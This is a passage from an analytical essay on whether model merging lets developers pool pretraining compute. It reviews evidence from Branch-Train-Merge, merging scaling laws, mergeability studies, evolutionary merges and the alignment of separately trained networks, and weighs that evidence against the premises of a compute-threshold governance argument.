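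Their other results don't support such a strong reading. At the same size, an ensemble with no seed phase scored 20.8, better than the one with the JavaScript seed, and a seed phase on all eight domains gave about 20. A narrow seed phase apparently wasted part of the budget. These were all ensembles, so the experiment doesn't show whether branches from a JavaScript seed can be averaged.

Li and colleagues then extended the method to 64 domains, adding experts in four batches and starting new ones from weighted averages of existing ones. The resulting ensemble of 64 experts, each with 350 million parameters, took 2,565 GPU-hours to train. It roughly matched an ordinary model of 1.3 billion parameters that took 6,144 GPU-hours. The paper's claim that the method matches a model trained with 2.5 times the compute comes from this comparison. But the ensemble has 22.4 billion parameters, about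 17 times as many as the ordinary model. Weighted averages of the 64 experts came close to the ensemble, again with a different weighting for each kind of text.

### What this changes in the argument

Branch-Train-Merge supports one part of premise 1 and weakens another. Separate developers cannot make their models mergeable just by agreeing on the same random starting weights, because the common base has to include some training. But merging is not limited to fine-tuned models, since the branches continued ordinary pretraining on raw text for half of all the updates and their averages could still be good models. The compute used for the merge therefore includes the training of those branches as well as the seed phase.

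The experiments give much less support to the idea that separate training runs can be added together. A single uniform average of the branches performed worse than one model trained with the same compute. Better results required either a separate average for each domain or an ensemble. Branch-Train-MiX, a successor, keeps the branches' feed-forward layers as separate components of a larger model and averages only the remaining weights.

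### Later and larger experiments

Later studies also find that averaging models fails without shared pretraining. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a study of how to train when data is scarce but compute is not, found that averages of independently pretrained language models scored close to random on benchmarks. When the models instead continued pretraining from a common checkpoint, their averages slightly outperformed ensembles. Yao, Zhang and Tian likewise write in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) that models usually need to share an early training path or have their weights realigned before a straight line between them avoids high loss.

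Ravanbakhsh and colleagues add a measurement of what sharing costs. They trained small transformers on text, split them at different points, and continued training the copies on the same data in different orders. They then measured how much an ensemble of the copies improved on the copies' average loss, and compared this with the improvement from entirely separate runs. The share of the improvement that disappears follows a simple rule:

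share lost ≈ 0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445

With 10% of training shared, an ensemble loses about 31% of the benefit. With half shared, it loses about 63%, and extending the rule to 90% gives a loss of about 82%. The rule describes ensembles, so it does not predict how well a weight average will perform. It does point to a tradeoff in pooling compute by merging, because a longer shared phase makes the branches' weights more likely to be compatible but leaves less to gain from averaging them.

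Recent developers of larger models have mostly split training into branches late. In *Trajectory Soup*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026) started from a checkpoint of Ling-3.0-Tiny (7.9 billion parameters, 1.3 billion active per token) that had already trained on 30 trillion tokens. They made branches that differed in data order, learning rate or other settings, and trained each for up to 600 billion more tokens. Even a branch trained for the full 600 billion shared about 98% of its training tokens with the others.

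Their equal-budget comparison comes close to testing whether several short runs can replace one long one, though only for this last stage of training. Merging three branches that split one run's token budget gave an average score of 68.72 across a large set of benchmarks, compared with 68.55 for the best average of checkpoints from a single run. When each branch received the full budget, the merge scored 68.96, and with five full-budget branches it scored 69.08. The gains remained after instruction fine-tuning.

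So pooling can work slightly better than continuing one run, but the conditions here favoured it because extra training had stopped helping the single run and eventually made it worse. Splitting the budget therefore gave up little. Huang and colleagues note that longer branches may be better earlier in training, when a longer run still makes substantial progress. This could explain why their similar branches gained from merging while the random-split branches in Branch-Train-Merge did worse than an ordinary run. The gains are also small enough for selection to matter, because Huang and colleagues used the same validation signal to choose checkpoints and to pick the configurations they reported. Their compute figures exclude the 30 trillion tokens before the split.

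Some released models have also used late branching. According to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026), the Allen Institute for AI made the final version of OLMo 2 1B by averaging three models from the second stage of its training. The developers of MobileLLM-Pro, a small language model, trained specialists in parallel near the end of pretraining and merged them into one model with fixed weights for each domain. According to the *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (2025), each specialist trained separately on 60 million tokens, after a phase that used 20 billion tokens to extend the model's context length.

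These larger projects confirm that averaging can be part of pretraining, but they don't test how short the shared phase could be. If eight developers each used ten times the ancestor's compute on their own branches, the shared phase would be just over 1% of the total. Averaging worked well for the CIFAR-10 networks after even more separate training relative to their shared phase. For language models, the closest evidence is still the 2022 experiment at 125 million and 350 million parameters, where averaging failed without a seed phase and worked best when well over half of the updates were shared.

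## What the base and the fine-tuned experts each contribute

Most people who merge language models use experts fine-tuned from a common base that a large developer has already fully pretrained. These experts share nearly all of their training, so merging them reveals little about how short the shared phase could be. Such merges are better evidence on premises 2 and 3, because they help show how much of a merged model's ability comes from its base and how much the experts add.

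### TIES and DARE

The main studies compare merging by plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE. Task arithmetic adds scaled task vectors to the base. TIES and DARE edit the task vectors first so that the experts interfere with each other less.

TIES sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero, on the assumption that they are mostly noise. For each weight, it adds up the remaining changes to decide whether the merge should move that weight up or down. It then averages only the changes in that direction. If three experts change a weight by +0.5, +0.3 and −0.2, the plain average is +0.2, but TIES ignores the −0.2 and moves the weight by +0.4.

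DARE randomly deletes some of the changes made by fine-tuning and enlarges the rest to compensate. With a drop rate of 80%, it keeps about one change in five and multiplies it by five, so the expected size of each change stays the same. The resulting task vectors overlap at fewer weights. A developer then combines them with task arithmetic or TIES. Yadav and colleagues tested the TIES version because it is more popular.

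### A scaling law for merges

Wang and colleagues, who proved the theorem about averaging k experts, also built 10,866 merged models to measure how loss depends on the number of experts and the size of the base model. They started with seven base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. From each base they fine-tuned nine experts, five in branches of mathematics and one each in physics, chemistry, biology and computer code. They trained every expert with the same settings for two passes through its data, a set of worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1.

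For the smaller bases, they merged every possible selection of experts. For bases above 8 billion parameters, they merged a sample of the selections. They measured each merge's loss on 30 million held-out tokens per domain and averaged the results over all selections of the same size. One formula fits these averages:

expected loss = L* + B × N^(−β) + A₀ × N^(−γ) / (k + b)

N is the size of the base in billions of parameters, and k is the number of experts. The first two terms form the floor, which falls as the base grows but never drops below L*. The last term is the penalty for having few experts. It has the 1/k shape that the theorem predicts, with a small correction b, and its strength can vary with the size of the base.

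Wang and colleagues fitted the constants separately for each domain and merging method. These are the values for the plain average in four of the nine domains:

| Domain | L* | B | β | A₀ | γ | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.181 | 0.115 | 0.42 | 0.052 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Code | 0.283 | 0.209 | 0.41 | 0.082 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Physics | 0.542 | 0.528 | 0.34 | 0.111 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Biology | 0.639 | 0.620 | 0.37 | 0.159 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

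The formula explains at least 98% of the variation in every domain. It also fits merges made from Llama and Gemma models, although the constants differ.

Wang and colleagues say that larger bases lower the floor and shrink the penalty for having few experts. For the plain average, the constants support the first claim much better than the second. In eight of the nine domains, γ is below 0.03, so the penalty is almost the same for a small base as for a large one. They calculate that a merge needs about 18 experts to bring its biology loss within 0.01 of the floor, whatever the size of the base. Code is the exception, where the number falls from eight experts on the smallest base to five at 32 billion parameters.

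### More experts or a larger base

The constants make it possible to compare adding experts with moving to a larger base. For biology, they predict these losses:

| Base size | 1 expert | 3 experts | 9 experts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.597 | 1.494 | 1.459 | 1.442 |
| 7B | 1.095 | 0.992 | 0.957 | 0.939 |
| 14B | 1.026 | 0.923 | 0.888 | 0.871 |
| 32B | 0.965 | 0.862 | 0.827 | 0.809 |

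On the smallest base, adding experts is a poor substitute for increasing the base's size. Going from one expert to nine lowers the loss by 0.138, but a single expert could reach the same loss on a base of about 0.8 billion parameters. On the 7-billion-parameter base, matching the same reduction with one expert would take a base of about 36 billion parameters, because enlarging an already large base lowers the loss less.

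But adding experts can lower the loss only so far. Even an unlimited number of experts on the 7-billion-parameter base would have a higher loss than three experts on the 14-billion-parameter base.

The measured averages over all nine domains follow the same pattern. At 0.5 billion parameters, the loss fell 9.5%, from 0.816 with one expert to 0.739 with nine. At 32 billion parameters, it fell 12.8%, from 0.493 to 0.430. With nine experts, the loss was 42% lower on the larger base than on the smaller one, though the larger base has 64 times as many parameters.

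The single-expert figures overstate the gains from merging for someone who could choose the right expert. In biology, the single-expert loss is an average over all nine experts, eight of which were trained on something else. A random selection of three experts includes the biology expert only a third of the time and a selection of nine always includes it, so part of the improvement comes from having the relevant expert in the merge. The comparison also starts from single experts rather than the untouched base, so the law does not measure how much nine experts improve on the base.

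Wang and colleagues find that most of the gain comes early. On the median curve, five experts deliver 85% of the improvement available from nine, and six deliver 90%. The gain levels off later in a larger pool that covers more subjects. In a further test with 16 experts made from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the average loss fell from 0.777 with two experts to 0.705 with six and 0.644 with all 16. Six experts delivered only 54% of that improvement, and it took ten to pass 80%. Returns still diminished. Going from two experts to four lowered the loss by about 0.022 per expert, while the last two each lowered it by less than 0.004.

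Experts also help neighbouring subjects more than distant ones. In merges on the 32-billion-parameter base, adding a physics expert lowered the biology loss by 0.074 on average, while adding an algebra expert raised the physics loss by 0.026. Some of the help between sciences may come from shared style, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the training solutions. The loss measures how well a merged model predicts held-out text from the same domains, so the model can improve by learning how such solutions are usually written.

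The choice of merging method mattered little at scale. On the 32-billion-parameter base, the four methods were within about 2% of each other once a merge had eight experts. Merging nine experts on all seven bases took only 1.1 to 1.4 GPU-hours per method, not counting the fine-tuning of the experts.

The main weakness of this evidence for the argument about compute is that it uses base size as a proxy for pretraining compute. If all the bases had trained on the same number of tokens, the usual formula would imply that the 14-billion-parameter base took twice as much compute as the 7-billion-parameter one. But the study doesn't include Qwen bases of the same size with different amounts of pretraining, so it cannot separate the effect of compute from the effect of size.

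The floor also depends on how the experts are trained. Wang and colleagues kept the fine-tuning recipe fixed, and they say that training the experts on more tokens would change the fitted constants, including the floor. The law therefore describes what happens when a developer adds more experts trained with the same recipe, and it cannot predict what a few experts trained for far longer would achieve.

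### What a merge loses from each specialist

A lower average loss can hide large losses of particular skills. Wang and colleagues also merged five experts made from Llama 3.1 8B, which specialised in mathematics, code, multilingual text, safety and following instructions. Averaged over all the benchmarks, single experts scored 0.411 and the merge of all five scored 0.469. On individual tests, the merge usually did worse than the best single expert:

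| Test | Best single expert | Merge of all five |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 83.5% | 67.9% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 46.8% | 27.2% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 54.5% | 25.1% |
| Writing code (HumanEval+) | 54.3% | 42.1% |
| Writing code (MBPP+) | 55.8% | 56.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 54.0% | 52.8% |

The merged model had more than half of the specialist's ability in harder mathematics but less than half in following instructions. It did better on average than the single experts because specialists do badly outside their own fields. On GSM8K, for example, the five experts averaged only 36.9%. The merged model is useful to someone who wants one model for everything, but it does not combine the experts' full abilities.

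### What makes a base strong

The earlier study by Yadav and colleagues directly compares weaker and stronger bases. They made 384 merges of PaLM-2 models with 1, 8, 24 and 64 billion parameters, using two, four, six or eight experts in each merge. Half of the merges used experts made from the ordinary pretrained model, and the rest used experts made from a version that had first been instruction-tuned, meaning fine-tuned on many tasks phrased as instructions. The instruction-tuning data left out the tasks used in the experiment.

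For each merge, they measured performance on the tasks that its own experts had trained on, as a share of what those specialists achieved. These are the results for task arithmetic at 8 billion parameters:

| Base | 2 experts | 8 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 66% | 39% |
| Instruction-tuned | 91% | 86% |

Adding experts made the merge worse in Yadav and colleagues' experiments but better in those of Wang and colleagues. Yadav and colleagues tested each merge only on the tasks of the experts in it, so each added expert diluted the ones already there. Wang and colleagues averaged over all selections of experts for each domain, so most small merges had no expert for the domain being tested, and adding experts made it more likely that the merge included one.

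Both bases had the same pretraining, and one merged much better because it had more fine-tuning. A merge inherits everything its experts have in common, including any shared instruction tuning, so evidence that merges depend on a strong base does not by itself show that they depend on pretraining compute. Instruction tuning does need a pretrained model, but this experiment did not vary the amount of pretraining at a given size.

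The percentages also need careful interpretation because each compares a merge with specialists made from the same base. If instruction tuning had already taught the base to do most of these tasks reasonably well, a merge could lose much of what its experts learned and still score close to them. The 86% may be due as much to the base's existing ability as to what the merge kept of the experts' changes.

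On tasks that none of the experts had trained on, merged models usually outperformed their base model. When the base was an ordinary pretrained model, the improvement was small except at 64 billion parameters, where it reached about 30%. Yadav and colleagues attribute that larger improvement to the base's poor starting performance.

With the instruction-tuned bases of 24 and 64 billion parameters, the merges improved as experts were added, and merges of more than six experts outperformed a single model trained on all eight groups of tasks. Yadav and colleagues suspect that averaging removes noise specific to each expert, which is the effect Wang and colleagues' theorem describes.

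### Which changes survive merging

Two studies from 2026 looked at individual experts to find out why some keep their skills in a merge and others lose them. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) gave each expert a mergeability score. They merged the expert with randomly chosen sets of other experts, tested each merge on that expert's task, and averaged the results, so an expert with a score of 1 keeps its skill in every merge.

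Their first experiment used single facts. They asked Llama 3.2 3B 1,931 multiple-choice questions about people, places and other entities, and it answered 1,107 correctly. For each of the remaining 824, they trained an adapter (a small set of weight changes) on the relevant Wikipedia page. This corrected 639 of the answers. They then merged these adapters in large random groups and checked which corrections survived.

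Corrections survived merging more often when the base model had been closer to the right answer. Rahamim and colleagues measured this closeness as the gap between the probability the base gave to its preferred answer and the probability it gave to the correct one. Other possible explanations predicted survival poorly. The size of the weight changes, for instance, had a rank correlation of only about 0.1 with the mergeability score.

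A second experiment, with 81 language tasks, gave a similar result. All the experts were fine-tuned from Mistral 7B Instruct and had at least 99% accuracy on their own tasks. After merging, experts lost the least accuracy on tasks the base model could already do fairly well.

Part of this second result is almost automatic, because diluting an expert's changes moves the model back towards the base, and a base that was already good at the task limits how far accuracy can fall. The experiment with facts is more informative, because the base had answered every question wrong. Even there, a near miss needs only a small change to become correct, and a diluted version of that change may still be enough. Both experiments are consistent with the idea that merging preserves refinements of what the base almost knows better than it preserves new knowledge.

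That pattern supports premise 3, but it is not a fixed limit. Rahamim and colleagues tried giving more weight to the experts for tasks where the base was weak. They tested this on four tasks, two that the base did well and two that it did badly. The merged model kept more of the fine-tuned performance on the weak tasks and lost little or nothing on the strong ones. Four tasks are too few to show how much this weighting can help.

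They also concluded that mergeability depends mainly on the expert itself, because the most robust adapters survived no matter what they were merged with. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Demystifying Mergeability*. They fine-tuned CLIP models on 20 image-classification tasks, merged all 190 possible pairs using five methods, and looked for measurements that could predict which pairs would merge well. The best combination of measurements differed between methods, but measurements of how closely the two models' gradients matched were useful for all five. A close match indicates that the two tasks call for compatible changes to the weights.

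The disagreement matters less for the role of the base than it may appear to, because none of the 28 measurements that Zhou and colleagues tried records how well the base could already do a task. Their study therefore doesn't test the main finding of Rahamim and colleagues. The settings also differ a lot. One study merged large groups of small adapters for language models, and the other merged pairs of fully fine-tuned image models. A single partner could plausibly influence the outcome more than one among fifty.

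The second study's predictions were also far from exact. On tasks left out of the fitting, the correlation between predicted and actual merge quality averaged 0.54 for one CLIP model and 0.65 for another. The base model's prior knowledge is the best predictor among the causes Rahamim and colleagues tested, but nobody can yet reliably predict whether a particular merge will work.

### A merge that beat its parents

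Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) describe the Japanese merge that Hyperdimensional cites as evidence against compute thresholds in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*. They wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese, so they merged Shisa Gamma, which is good at Japanese, with WizardMath and Abel, which are good at mathematics in English. All three have about 7 billion parameters and descend from Mistral 7B, an open base model from the French company Mistral.

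In its own account of the work, Sakana AI (2024) says that its researchers first tried to merge Japanese and mathematics models by hand and could not find a good recipe. They then automated the search:

1. An evolutionary algorithm proposes a batch of recipes. Each recipe uses TIES with DARE, and specifies for every layer how many of each parent's changes to keep and how strongly to weight them.
2. The researchers build the merged models and give them a set of Japanese mathematics problems.
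3. The algorithm uses the scores to propose a new batch that resembles the best recipes so far.
4. After 100 to 150 rounds, they take the highest-scoring model and test it once on a separate set of problems.

The winner answered far more of the separate test problems correctly than any of its parents. It also did better on a group of nine general tests of Japanese, which the search had not used:

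| Model | Average on nine Japanese tests |
|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma | 66.1 |
| WizardMath | 60.1 |
| Abel | 56.5 |
| Merged model | 70.5 |

Most of the gain in mathematics probably comes from combining skills that the parent models already had. A model that can do the mathematics but reads Japanese poorly will fail many Japanese problems, and so will a model that reads Japanese well but is weak at mathematics. A merged model with both skills can score much higher without being better at either one than the best parent. The search also adjusts only a few mixing numbers per layer, which leaves very little room to store new facts or methods, so the merged model's knowledge of Japanese and mathematics has to come from the parents' weights.

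A second merge from the same project gives a clearer example. The researchers combined Shisa Gamma with LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, which answers questions about images, mainly in English. In one test, the merged model called a traffic light's "go" signal blue, as Japanese speakers do, where most other models would call it green. Presumably Shisa Gamma, the Japanese model, contributed the knowledge of that convention, and LLaVA contributed the ability to recognise the light.

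Tuning to the benchmark still plays some part. The search ran for more than a hundred rounds with Japanese mathematics scores as its only goal, so the recipe suits that kind of problem. Using a separate test set rules out memorisation of the answers, but not adaptation to the format. The nine general tests are better evidence of a broader improvement, because the search did not optimise for them, and Sakana AI reports high scores on several that are unrelated to mathematics. However, the merge's average lead of 4.4 points over Shisa Gamma can mislead, because a 40-point rise on one of the nine tests would produce it.

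Sakana AI also points out that the merged model outscored earlier Japanese models with 70 billion parameters. The result shows how good a small model can become at particular tasks, but it isn't a fair test of merging against pretraining. The larger models came from different bases and data, and Shisa Gamma had already scored 66.1 before any merging. A fairer test would be to train one model from Mistral 7B on all three parents' data, or to use the parents' combined compute for a single training run. Akiba and colleagues say their method saves compute by reusing parts of models that had already taken considerable resources to train.

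The search also takes compute, because the algorithm has to test every candidate on a set of problems before ranking it. Crisostomi describes a method, MERGE³, that reduces the compute needed for this evaluation by a factor of up to 50. Even without that reduction, the search involves no gradient-based training, and Sakana AI describes its compute needs as relatively small.

Other developers have used merging to get the benefits of another group's expensive fine-tuning. *Achieving GPT-4o level performance in astronomy* describes AstroSage, a model that an academic group made by training Llama 3.1 8B further on astronomy. Its knowledge of the subject was strong, but it was weaker in conversation and at following instructions about style. The group attributed this to the much more extensive fine-tuning behind Meta's own chat version of the same base. They merged the two models, giving their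 own a weight of 0.75 and Meta's 0.25. The merged model followed instructions better and scored higher on an astronomy test.

AstroSage and the Japanese merge both combine training that different groups did separately, so merging does let a developer benefit from other people's compute. In both cases, that training was done on top of a shared base model. Akiba and colleagues note that only models with a shared base can have their weights merged. They also searched for ways to stack whole layers from different models, which does not require a shared base. But stacking leaves each layer's weights unchanged and can make the model larger, so it does not compress several models into one of the same size.

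## Merging networks that were pretrained separately

The strongest evidence against premise 1 comes from researchers who align two separately trained networks before averaging them. They use weight symmetries to rewrite one network with different weights that compute the same function, so that similar features sit at the same positions in both networks. If this worked well for language models, developers could each pretrain a model without a common ancestor, then align and average the results.

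### Reordering the neurons

Git Re-Basin (Ainsworth et al., 2022) aligned image classifiers by reordering their neurons. Its weight-matching method searches for the neuron order that brings the second network's weights closest to the first's. Because the best order in one layer depends on the order in the neighbouring layers, the algorithm solves for one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeats this until the order stops changing.

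Reordering neurons removed most of the loss barrier only in very wide networks. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 needed 32 times its normal width and VGG-16 needed four times, according to *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada et al., 2025). The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so a network 32 times as wide has about 1,000 times as many weights.

In *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024), Verma and Elbayad took five BERT language models that had started from different random weights and matched units whose activity rose and fell together on the same text. According to Theus and colleagues, this lowered the barriers compared with naive averaging but did not eliminate them.

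### Learning the alignment

Theus and colleagues, who classified the symmetries of transformers, got further by choosing the alignment that gives the merged model a low loss. Their method, learned matching, takes two finished models, A and B:

1. Weight matching gives a first estimate of the right order for B's neurons and attention heads, and of the right rotation for its residual stream.
2. The algorithm applies these changes to B.
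3. It blends A with the realigned B, choosing a random share of A between 40% and 60%, and measures the blend's loss on a batch of training data.
4. It adjusts the order and rotation in the direction that lowers this loss, keeping both valid, and returns to step 2.

Alignment resembles training, but it never changes what A or B computes, and it takes much less computation. For small GPT-2-style language models, alignment took a quarter of a pass through the data, while training each model took five passes.

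On two datasets of small photographs, learned matching reduced the barriers between separately trained vision transformers from 1.69 and 2.46 to zero. The six-layer language models, trained on a collection of books, were harder to align, and their barrier fell from 4.35 to 0.41. When Theus and colleagues allowed the residual stream to be reordered but not rotated, the barrier was still 1.58, so the rotations matter in practice.

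### Alignment at a billion parameters

Li and Shen (2026) extended the method to much larger models in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. Their version, dual learned matching, differs from the original in three ways.

- Both models get a transformation of their own, so they can move towards a shared coordinate system. In the original method, B has to fit A.
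- The algorithm samples blends from the whole line between the models, not only from its middle.
- The order of neurons and heads stays as weight matching left it. The algorithm learns only the continuous changes, which are the rotation and scale of the residual stream and the matrices that cancel out inside each attention head.

Li and Shen prove that transforming both models can achieve no more than transforming one, since any pair of transformations is equivalent to a single transformation of one model relative to the other. The improvement must therefore come from an easier search. They suggest that each model needs a simpler change when both can be transformed.

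Most of their language experiments use Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. Each size comes in two versions that trained on about 300 billion tokens. One learned from a large collection of text called the Pile, and the other from a copy of the Pile without duplicate documents. These are the barriers between the two versions, measured on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles:

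| Model size | No alignment | Weight matching | Learned matching | Dual learned matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| 410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Weight matching had almost no effect on its own, and at the two larger sizes it made the barrier worse. Most of the improvement from 0.42 to 0.23 came from better handling of the continuous changes. A version that had those refinements but moved only one model reached 0.28.

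The barrier was also low for the largest Pythia pair, at 6.9 billion parameters, falling from 3.74 to 0.18 after about a day of alignment on four GPUs. Barriers after alignment were higher in other model families. The barrier was 0.55 between two 1.8-billion-parameter models, one trained on the Pile and the other on educational web pages, and 1.53 between two versions of OLMo-7B. The OLMo parents had perplexities of 10.8 and 11.6, while their aligned average had a perplexity of 51.8. Li and Shen conclude that something other than size, such as data, initialisation or the course of training, affects whether two models can be aligned.

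### Low barriers and lost skills

The merged model is still worse than the two original Pythia-1B models, although a barrier of 0.23 is small compared with 4.60. The originals each have a perplexity of about 17.7 on WikiText, and their average after alignment has a perplexity of 22.25. By the usual formula, each original took about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, so the merged model required twice the training compute of either one and performed worse.

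On multiple-choice tests, the damage is larger than the barrier suggests:

| Test | Guessing | One Pythia-410M | One Pythia-1B | Merge of two Pythia-1B models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 50% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 56.4% |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 25% | 81.5% | 83.9% | 64.4% |
| Easier school science (ARC-Easy) | 25% | 51.9% | 56.7% | 37.2% |

The merge kept about two thirds of the parent's advantage over guessing on SciQ, and less than 40% on the other two tests. A single Pythia-410M scored higher on all three, even though training it took about a fifth of the compute used for the two larger models.

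Learned matching lowered the barrier further, to 0.42, but its merge scored 64.8% on SciQ, only slightly more than the merge from dual matching. Blending the large vision transformers also reduced accuracy. The parents recognised 85.8% and 83.0% of test images correctly, while the worst blend on the line between them recognised 69.4%.

In the Pythia result, a blend of 90% of one model and 10% of the other has a perplexity of about 13, below the 17.7 of either parent. If this apparent improvement came from combining what the two models learned, it would be important evidence against the governance argument.

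More likely, the alignment adapted these blends to WikiText. Li and Shen trained the transformations on WikiText articles and measured perplexity on other WikiText articles. Training used about 410 million tokens, and the transformation of a 1B model has more than ten million adjustable numbers. The transformation cancels out at either end of the line, leaving the parent unchanged, but it does not cancel between the ends, so training can make the blends better at predicting encyclopedia text. Without alignment there is no such dip, and the 90/10 blends have perplexities of about 24. A gain from pooling knowledge would also probably be largest near the middle of the line, where both models contribute equally, but perplexity is highest there.

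Briefly tuning one parent on the same articles would help separate the two explanations. Until someone does this, the dips are weak evidence that the models gained anything from each other. The midpoint probably benefited from the same adaptation, so the barrier on other kinds of text may be higher than 0.23. A higher barrier would fit the poor scores on the multiple-choice tests.

Li and Shen attribute the lost skills partly to their small alignment budget and the lack of training on such tasks. This is a reasonable objection to treating their scores as a limit, since the alignment used about one seven-hundredth as many tokens as each parent's pretraining and could be tried with a larger and more varied set of text. So far, the experiments show that separately trained language models can be made much more compatible, but they don't show that averaging them produces a stronger model.

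### Did the paired models share a starting point?

Li and Shen describe their pairs as independently trained, but the two networks in a Pythia pair may have started from the same random weights before being trained separately.

The evidence comes from *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, which describes an attempt to repeat one of the Pythia training runs and compares the weights of the two 2.8-billion-parameter versions early in training. After 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, their cosine similarity was 0.993. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of weights point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Networks with different random starts would have been much less similar, so these two very probably began with the same weights.

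By the end of training, the similarity had fallen to 0.43, still far enough from zero to suggest that many neurons had kept roughly the same roles in both models. EleutherAI's *pythia 160m seed1*, a page describing one of the Pythia variants, lists a single random seed for the original models but does not cover the versions trained on data without duplicates. The similarity measurements cover only the 2.8-billion-parameter pair, so they do not show whether the same is true of Pythia-1B or OLMo-7B.

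Earlier experiments showed that starting networks from the same random weights is usually not enough to make plain averaging work, and the unaligned Pythia models also have high barriers. But a shared start may make alignment easier, because less has to be rearranged. The Pythia results could therefore overstate how well alignment would work for models from developers who never coordinated.

Suitable models for a cleaner test already exist. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used versions of Pythia-160M that differ in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. Its experiments also suggest that shared starting weights can leave traces that last through pretraining. The researchers gave one model a preference for one animal, had it generate number sequences, and fine-tuned a second model on those numbers to see whether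 it picked up the preference.

The second model's preference exceeded that of every control model in 47% of runs when the two models had the same starting weights but a different data order, and in 19% when the starting weights also differed. Tang and colleagues did not find the same advantage for shared starting weights in OLMo models, so the effect may depend on the model family.

Theus and colleagues provide better evidence on this point, because they used different random seeds to train the vision transformers they merged. But those models are tiny compared with Pythia-1B, so the evidence for alignment is clearest for small models and less clear for the larger language models that matter to regulators.

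### Networks wide enough to hold both models

Alignment is meant to put similar features in the same place. Another approach keeps the two models' features separate so that the merged network can use both, which requires spare neurons.

The two-neuron network that computes |x| can illustrate this if it has two extra neurons. Suppose that one training run uses the first two neurons and another run uses the last two:

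| | Input weights | Output weights | Output for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 3 |
| Model B | 0, 0, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 3 |
| Average | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6 |

The averaged network outputs half of |x|, and doubling the output corrects this. Without the spare neurons, averaging two versions of this network gave zero for every input. Adding the weights also works here, and gives the sum of the two models' outputs.

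Ito and colleagues found that wide image classifiers behave in much this way without any reordering. Most neurons in their wide networks were nearly idle, and the active neurons of one model seldom coincided with those of another. As a result, one model's weights had almost no effect on the other model's signals, a property they call reciprocal orthogonality. If it holds exactly and the neurons respond additively, layer ℓ of the average outputs

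(½)^ℓ × (model A's output at layer ℓ + model B's output at layer ℓ)

The signal shrinks by half at every layer because averaging halves each model's weights. In a classifier, this does not change which class gets the highest score, so the merged model predicts the same class as an ensemble of the two models. But the shrinkage makes the predicted probabilities too even, which raises the loss. Ito and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the final scores by a constant.

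Averaging two VGG-11 networks, each 16 times the normal width, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.3 percentage points. For ResNet-20 at 32 times its normal width, the drop was 2.7 points. These results also depended on strong weight decay, a training setting that pulls weights towards zero. With weaker decay, fewer neurons stayed idle and large barriers returned.

Such width is expensive. A network 16 times as wide has roughly 256 times as many weights and takes about that much more compute to run. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, reduced the need for it by reordering neurons before merging. Git Re-Basin pairs neurons that have similar weights, but this method looks for an order in which each model interferes as little as possible with the other. These are the results on CIFAR-10 for VGG-11 at its normal width:

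| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original models | 86.7% |
| Plain average | 60.9% |
| Average after weight matching | 80.4% |
| Average after reordering to reduce interference | 87.1% |

ResNet-20 still needed extra width. At 16 times the normal width, the merged model matched the originals' accuracy of about 92%.

In the 2026 experiments, Ito and colleagues also trained one ResNet-20 on five of CIFAR-10's ten classes and another on the other five. They then reordered the neurons and added the weights together. On test images from all ten classes, the merged network scored 83.3%, while an ensemble of the two scored 79.5%. The task was easier than ordinary CIFAR-10 because the merged network had only five outputs, each representing one class from each half, but the two original networks had shared neither pretraining nor training images.

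This is the clearest counterexample to the "only" in premise 1. Developers cannot yet use it to pool pretraining compute, because all of these experiments used small image classifiers, and Ito and colleagues leave language models to future work. A more basic obstacle is that two models fit into one without loss only if each needs only part of the network's capacity. A large language model that uses most of its capacity probably has much less room for a second model than a classifier of small photographs does.

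### Merging models of different shapes

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transport and Merge*, combine networks of different shapes by transferring weights from a large language model to a smaller one. They use the following procedure:

1. They run both models on the same small set of texts and record the activity of their internal features.
2. They measure how strongly each feature in the small model correlates with each feature in the large one. An optimal-transport algorithm turns these correlations into a soft matching, in which one feature can correspond to a mixture of several others. A similar step matches the layers.
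3. They use the matching to translate the large model's weights into the small model's coordinates.
4. They blend the translated weights into the small model, but only at its most active neurons. A blend with about 5–15% of the translated weights generally worked best.
5. They can then fine-tune the small model while keeping the transferred part fixed.

In most experiments, the small model had about 1 billion parameters and specialised in a language or subject with little training data. Merging an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into a Malaysian one raised the Malaysian model's average over five groups of questions from 41.7% to 44.5%, and fine-tuning afterwards raised it to 46.5%. Indonesian results improved by less than one point in total. In Cantonese, the score rose from 25.3% to 27.4%, but the small model started close to the 25% that guessing would give.

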